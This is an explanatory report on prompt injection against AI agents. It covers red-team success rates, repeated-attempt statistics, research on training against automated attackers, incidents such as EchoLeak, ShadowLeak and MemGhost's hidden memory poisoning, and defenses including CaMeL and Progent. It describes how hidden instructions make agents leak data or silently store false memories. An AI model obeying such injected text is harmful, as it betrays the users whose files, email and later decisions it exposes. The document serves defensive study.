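In scenarios outside its training, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. Humans did better than automated attackers in Nasr and colleagues' competition, but the models, scenarios and human effort all differed. GPT-Red also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

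GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, resisted GPT-Red much better than earlier models did. It failed on 0.05% of direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had lower rates, according to the safety report OpenAI published with the model in September, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports OpenAI's October results for another GPT-6 model. The table converts the GPT-6 models' robustness scores into failure rates.

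| Model | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |

Indirect injection is probably harder to resist because an agent has to use the material the attack is hidden in. A model can refuse a user who tries to override the developer's instructions, but an agent that abandons an email over a suspicious sentence also fails the person who asked for a summary.

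These results are evidence against Perez and Ribeiro's suggestion that more capable models are more vulnerable. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model it had broadly released at the time, yet its failure rate on indirect injections was about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI also reports that training against GPT-Red did not reduce GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests more often.

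The low rates are for attacks by GPT-Red, which OpenAI had also used to train the models it was testing, though the test scenarios were new. An average can also hide a type of attack that works much more often. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of direct injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI puts its success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol below 10%, which could still be far above the 0.05% average.

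The security company Gray Swan tested the models with 1,810 indirect injections selected from public attack competitions held earlier in 2026. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. That is about a threefold improvement, compared with eighteenfold against GPT-Red. Astra is clearly more robust to attacks from other sources too, but OpenAI's own test probably exaggerates the improvement.

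Gray Swan's test shows that a fixed list of attacks can still be demanding if the attacks are recent and good, but older lists become too easy. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, a newer version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against known attacks placed in connected services. OpenAI dropped that test the following month because recent models had no room left to improve on it.

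A model's robustness can also decline from one version to the next. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance in its November models and adjusted which high-risk requests those models refuse. Resistance to prompt injection could decline in the same way.

### Repeated attempts and comparisons between companies

Even the low rates of the newest models add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

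1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 indirect injection attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, each with a 3.77% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 54% of the time (1 − 0.9623²⁰ ≈ 0.54). For direct injection, where the model's attack success rate is 0.05%, the chance would be about 1%. GPT-6 Astra's rate for indirect injection is 0.21%, which gives a chance of about 4% over 20 attempts.

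Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always succeeded in 3.77% of situations and never in the rest, the average success rate would still be 3.77%, but 20 attempts in the same situation would do no better than one. If the chance of success varies between situations but stays constant across attempts in the same situation, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is between 3.77% and 54%.

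Repeated attempts made attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that attacks on an agent that operates a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, both without additional safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the second figure would have been almost exactly 100%, so attacks evidently kept failing in some situations. The small variation between runs in Perez and Ribeiro's experiments suggested the same about GPT-3 applications.

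Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, as the sudden breakthroughs in Deep and colleagues' study show. A single planted web page can also reach thousands of agents, which gives the attacker many attempts. A company can block an account after repeated failures, but this works better against direct injection, where the company can see who is typing.

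Companies also count attempts differently, which is one reason their figures are not directly comparable. VentureBeat pointed out that in spring 2026, Anthropic tested four kinds of agent use with an adaptive attacker, while OpenAI reported a single score for known attacks on connected services. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 was 0.963, where higher is better, but Anthropic published attack success rates, where lower is better. Even on the same scale, OpenAI's 3.7% failure rate on known attacks would not show whether GPT-5.5 was safer than a Claude model against an attacker that adapts.

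Additional safeguards also make a large difference. In one of Anthropic's tests, the lowest rate in the table was 5.9%, for Claude Mythos Preview, but Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell to 0.5% when Anthropic turned on its safeguards. A fair comparison would need the same attacker, tasks, safeguards and number of attempts for every model. Gray Swan's test comes closer to this than the companies' own figures, at least for the two OpenAI models.

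### Whether more training attacks make a stronger defense

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether training against an automated attacker is a matter of collecting as many successful attacks as possible. They used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both train a language model to write indirect injections. They ran each tool on 560 practice tasks, then used the successful attacks to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B.

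PISmith looked like a better tool than RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues then tested the trained agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using one fixed attack and two adaptive search programs that had not been used in training. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack and the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when not under attack. The agents were trained either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on examples of correct actions.

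| Model and training | Attack success, RL-Hammer | Attack success, PISmith | Tasks completed, RL-Hammer | Tasks completed, PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.64% | 60.82% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.48% | 53.61% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.90% | 25.77% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.46% | 16.49% |

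The larger collection produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four comparisons, though training on either collection evidently made Qwen3-4B less vulnerable than it had been. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained model.

Only one of the four gaps is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11. With 40 tasks in each sample, that is a 20-point difference with a margin of error of about 21 points. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each. The low rates for the fine-tuned Llama-8B agents are also less reassuring than they look, because an agent that rarely finishes anything is hard to hijack. These agents completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.21% before training.

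He and colleagues suggest that the tools kept producing similar attacks. Once a tool finds a type of attack that works, it can keep earning rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing the same idea. An agent trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist one idea but remain vulnerable to others.

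To check this, the researchers used a language model to describe how each successful attack worked, and broke the descriptions into basic strategies. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far accounted for attacks from an unrelated source. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the early stages, even as its collection grew. This supports the explanation, though the measurement depends on a language model's judgment of what counts as the same strategy.

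RL-Hammer and PISmith both trained against a model that did not change, so a successful trick kept working. GPT-Red's defenders learned during its training, which should discourage repetition, and OpenAI reports that this led to more diverse attacks. He et al. kept the target model fixed but gave their own tool, PIPETTE, an extra reward for successful attacks that used a new strategy. PIPETTE's scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. When they trained agents on the attacks, they gave feedback on individual steps instead of a single pass or fail for the whole task. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%. Adaptive attackers still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks across the three models tested.

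## Attacks on real products and defenses outside the model

Attack success rates are a poor measure of damage, which depends on what the hijacked application can do. Most GPT-3 applications could only display text. Later products could also search private files, send email and store information for future use.

### From a Twitter bot to agents with memory

In September 2022, Twitter users hijacked a bot run by Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs. The bot used GPT-3 to reply to tweets about remote work. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) describes how users made it repeat ridiculous and embarrassing phrases. Hundreds of people joined in, and the bot soon shut down. Because the bot could only post replies, the attack did little more than embarrass the company. Willison told Ars Technica that an attack probably didn't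 matter if the attacker was the only person who saw the result.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, put much more at risk. Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. The startup Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025, and it is listed in the public catalog of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. An attacker only had to email someone hidden instructions. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Copilot would read the email, follow the instructions and collect sensitive data from internal files, without the user clicking on anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that Copilot then put the data into a web request that the attacker could observe.

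Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organizations at risk. An attacker could have taken anything Copilot had access to, including chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, partly because it found further problems after a first attempt in April.

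Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak on a product that many companies were using, but there is no evidence that anyone used it against a customer. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected, and Gruss knew of no targets. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation three days after the flaw became public, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026) demonstrated an attack whose effects could outlast a single task. It targeted personal agents that keep a long-term memory, such as OpenClaw, which can access its owner's files, email and payment services and had more than 220,000 deployed copies by April. The researchers trained a model, MemGhost, to write a single email that makes the agent save a false fact or preference without mentioning it to the user. MemGhost received no feedback from the target agent. It succeeded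 in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on a Claude-based agent.

People who let such an agent read their email were exposed to this attack. The agent might act on the false memory long after the email arrived, so they could lose control of later decisions. The researchers used a working email system but attacked their own test agents, so the experiment harmed nobody.

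Several July attacks had different causes, although *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups them as examples of one flaw. In one, any other browser extension could forge a user's click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, because Claude for Chrome didn't check whether the click was real. Programmers can fix that with an ordinary check, but no such check can determine which sentences in an email Copilot or OpenClaw should obey.

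In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were also developing indirect injection tools to target AI agents. This is evidence of intent, but it doesn't establish how many people have lost money or data.

### What incident reports leave out

These cases don't show how often attacks are attempted or how often they succeed. Researchers choose which products to examine and usually publish only when an attack works, so their reports overrepresent successful attacks. Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI knows how many injected emails Copilot or ChatGPT has received, or what share of them failed.

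Successful attacks may also go unnoticed. The Twitter bot's replies were public, but a data thief has reason to avoid attention. Gruss said that Copilot hid the source of the EchoLeak instructions, so the user could not trace the attack. Another flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the victim's browser and company security software might therefore have no record of the theft.

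Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it was better placed than its customers to notice an attack. Its statement that it knew of no exploitation of EchoLeak is meaningful evidence, but it doesn't rule out an attack that Microsoft missed. Better records would help detect such attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to log a model's inputs, outputs and use of tools, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may give them away.

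### Whether the flaw is structural

Some security experts think prompt injection will persist because of how language models work. Their argument starts with why the comparison to SQL injection, which gave the problem its name, fails. Developers largely defeated SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately. The database works out the command's structure before inserting the text, so if someone enters a command to delete a table as a username, the database searches for a user with that name instead of running the command.

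A language model lacks the separation between instructions and data that Willison had hoped for in 2022, because it reads both as one sequence of tokens. Training on examples can make it less likely to obey text in certain places, but does not guarantee that it won't. StruQ's code, for example, reliably marks where the data begins, as a parameterized query does, but the model can still obey an instruction in the data.

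In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, concluded in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its authority. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks developers can only make a language model's confusion less likely and less harmful, and that they should not use one where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

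*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar view from Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works at Pillar Security. At a conference in June 2026, Fogel said that prompt injection is an unsolved architectural problem because no reliable mechanism enforces different privileges within a single sequence of tokens. Fogel added that the danger had grown because a successful injection could now set off a chain of actions.

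The argument explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will resist every attack, but it doesn't establish how often a model must fail. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) defend the claim that training offers no guarantee, but not the stronger claim that it always fails.

One could reply that people also fall for fraud, and that companies manage the risk with staff training, payment limits and second signatures rather than waiting for employees who can never be deceived. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, set a similar standard in October 2025, when he said users should eventually be able to trust the company's browser agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21% against GPT-Red suggests that training can make at least some kinds of failure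 rare.

The comparison with fraud has limits. A con artist has to deceive employees one at a time, but one planted web page can reach thousands of agents. If it hijacked 0.21% of 10,000 agents, the attacker would control about 21 of them. Willison also objects that social consequences help keep a human colleague honest, while nobody can hold an AI system accountable. But OpenAI can look for new attacks across all its users and respond for everyone at once, which Willison considers an advantage.

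The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Stuckey called prompt injection an unsolved problem and expected attackers to spend significant time and resources trying to exploit it. OpenAI has since described it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C accepts that training and clearer marking of data can make attacks harder, and Fogel recommends monitoring and rapid containment. They differ mainly over how much access an agent should have while some attacks still succeed. A 0.21% failure rate may be tolerable for an agent that fills a shopping cart, but not for one that can empty a bank account.

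### Limiting an agent's access

Developers can limit the damage from prompt injection without making the model more robust. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities in a session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. Copilot had all three when Aim found EchoLeak.

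The rule is easy to apply, but following it does not make an agent safe. Willison pointed out that an agent with no private data can still do harm if it reads untrusted text and can change things. Meta replied that its second category covers any system that matters, not only private ones, but it also relabeled combinations of two abilities from "safe" to "lower risk". Fogel called the rule a helpful heuristic and said researchers had already demonstrated attacks on agents with only two of the abilities.

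It also rules out many of the tasks people want agents for. An assistant that answers email has to read strangers' messages, search private files and send replies. Asking the user to approve every step would remove much of the benefit. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and he proposed dividing the work between two models instead.

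### Two models and CaMeL

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email meeting minutes to Bob, whose address is in the minutes. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the minutes telling the assistant to find passwords in the user's inbox and send them to the attacker. An ordinary agent reads the request and the minutes together, so it may follow the hidden instruction as well as the user's request.

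In Willison's design, a privileged model has access to tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, the controller, passes material between them. The assistant would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and asks for the minutes.
2. The controller fetches them and stores them as $VAR1. The privileged model sees only this name.
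3. The privileged model asks for Bob's address, and the controller gives the minutes to the quarantined model.
4. The quarantined model finds an address, which the controller stores as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to send $VAR1 to $VAR2.

The quarantined model may follow the hidden instruction, but it can't search the inbox. Only the privileged model can do that, and it never receives the instruction, so the attacker can't add a step to the plan.

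Willison described his own solution as "pretty bad" because it was complicated to build and made assistants less pleasant to use. Google DeepMind researchers later found that a hidden instruction could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The controller would then carry out the correct plan but send the minutes to the attacker.

The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL in 2025 to prevent this. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to each piece of data. The tags record where the data came from and who may read it, and anything derived from the data carries that history.

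In the example, the interpreter has a record that the address came from the minutes, which are untrusted. Before sending the email, it checks the address against a security policy. If Bob's address is on the user's list of trusted contacts, the email goes out. If the quarantined model returns an unknown address, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user to approve it. Like the output filter that Deep and colleagues tested, the interpreter is ordinary code that no wording can override.

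Narisetty and colleagues give CaMeL's reported results on AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday agent tasks. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. CaMeL offers a much stronger kind of protection with a modest loss of usefulness, though the extra tokens make each task more expensive.

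CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't rewrite the plan or make the interpreter take an action the policy forbids. This guarantee holds only if the policies are correct and data is correctly labeled as trusted or untrusted. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and a user who pastes a stranger's text into a request mistakenly labels it as trusted. Users who are frequently asked for approval may also start approving every request, including one to send an email to the attacker.

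CaMeL's guarantee does not cover some attacks. If the user asks for a summary of the minutes, a hidden instruction can still make the summary misleading, and CaMeL's designers did not try to prevent this. They also demonstrated two side channels, which leak information indirectly. In one, an attacker causes an error under certain conditions and learns something from whether the program stops.

Other tasks require untrusted text to influence the plan. A user might ask an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar. The sender then legitimately decides what the agent does, so the defense can't stop the email from influencing any decision. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for such defenses, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure.

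### The June 2026 test against an adaptive attacker

CaMeL's figures come from a fixed test, and the previous generation of defenses also did well on fixed tests. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent, another defense that works outside the model. Progent checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a second language model writes them and can update them as the agent works. The researchers tried to make this second model permit a harmful action.

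The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to act as the agent and to write the rules. They ran the experiment three times on part of AgentDojo. The table gives average attack success rates and the share of tasks the agent completed during the standard attack.

| Application | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, Progent |
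|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent reduced the average success rate of the standard attack to about a sixth. The banking results are the most convincing, because attacks succeeded much less often while the agent completed as many tasks as before. In Slack, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks, so some attacks may have failed only because it was doing less. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent's security, since no attack worked there even without it. Progent also required about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task.

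The adaptive attack succeeded less often on average than the standard one, which suggests that it was weak. An attacker who used the better of the two for each application would have succeeded about 4.8% of the time. The researchers did not try the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, so we can't tell whether the defense was strong or the attack was poor. They suspect that disguising the harmful action as harmless also made the agent less likely to carry it out.

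This test was much easier than the one Nasr and colleagues gave the earlier defenses. Narisetty and colleagues tried one type of handwritten attack on one defense and one weak model. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. They acknowledge most of these limits and describe the result as "consistent with" greater robustness, not proof of it.

The result is even weaker evidence about CaMeL, which they did not test. Progent lets a language model change the rules, while CaMeL checks actions against policies that users set, so an attacker would need a different approach, such as causing harm using only actions that the rules already allow. Fogel said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, because the agent already had permission to run everything the attacker needed. Narisetty and colleagues name this kind of attack as the next one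 to test.
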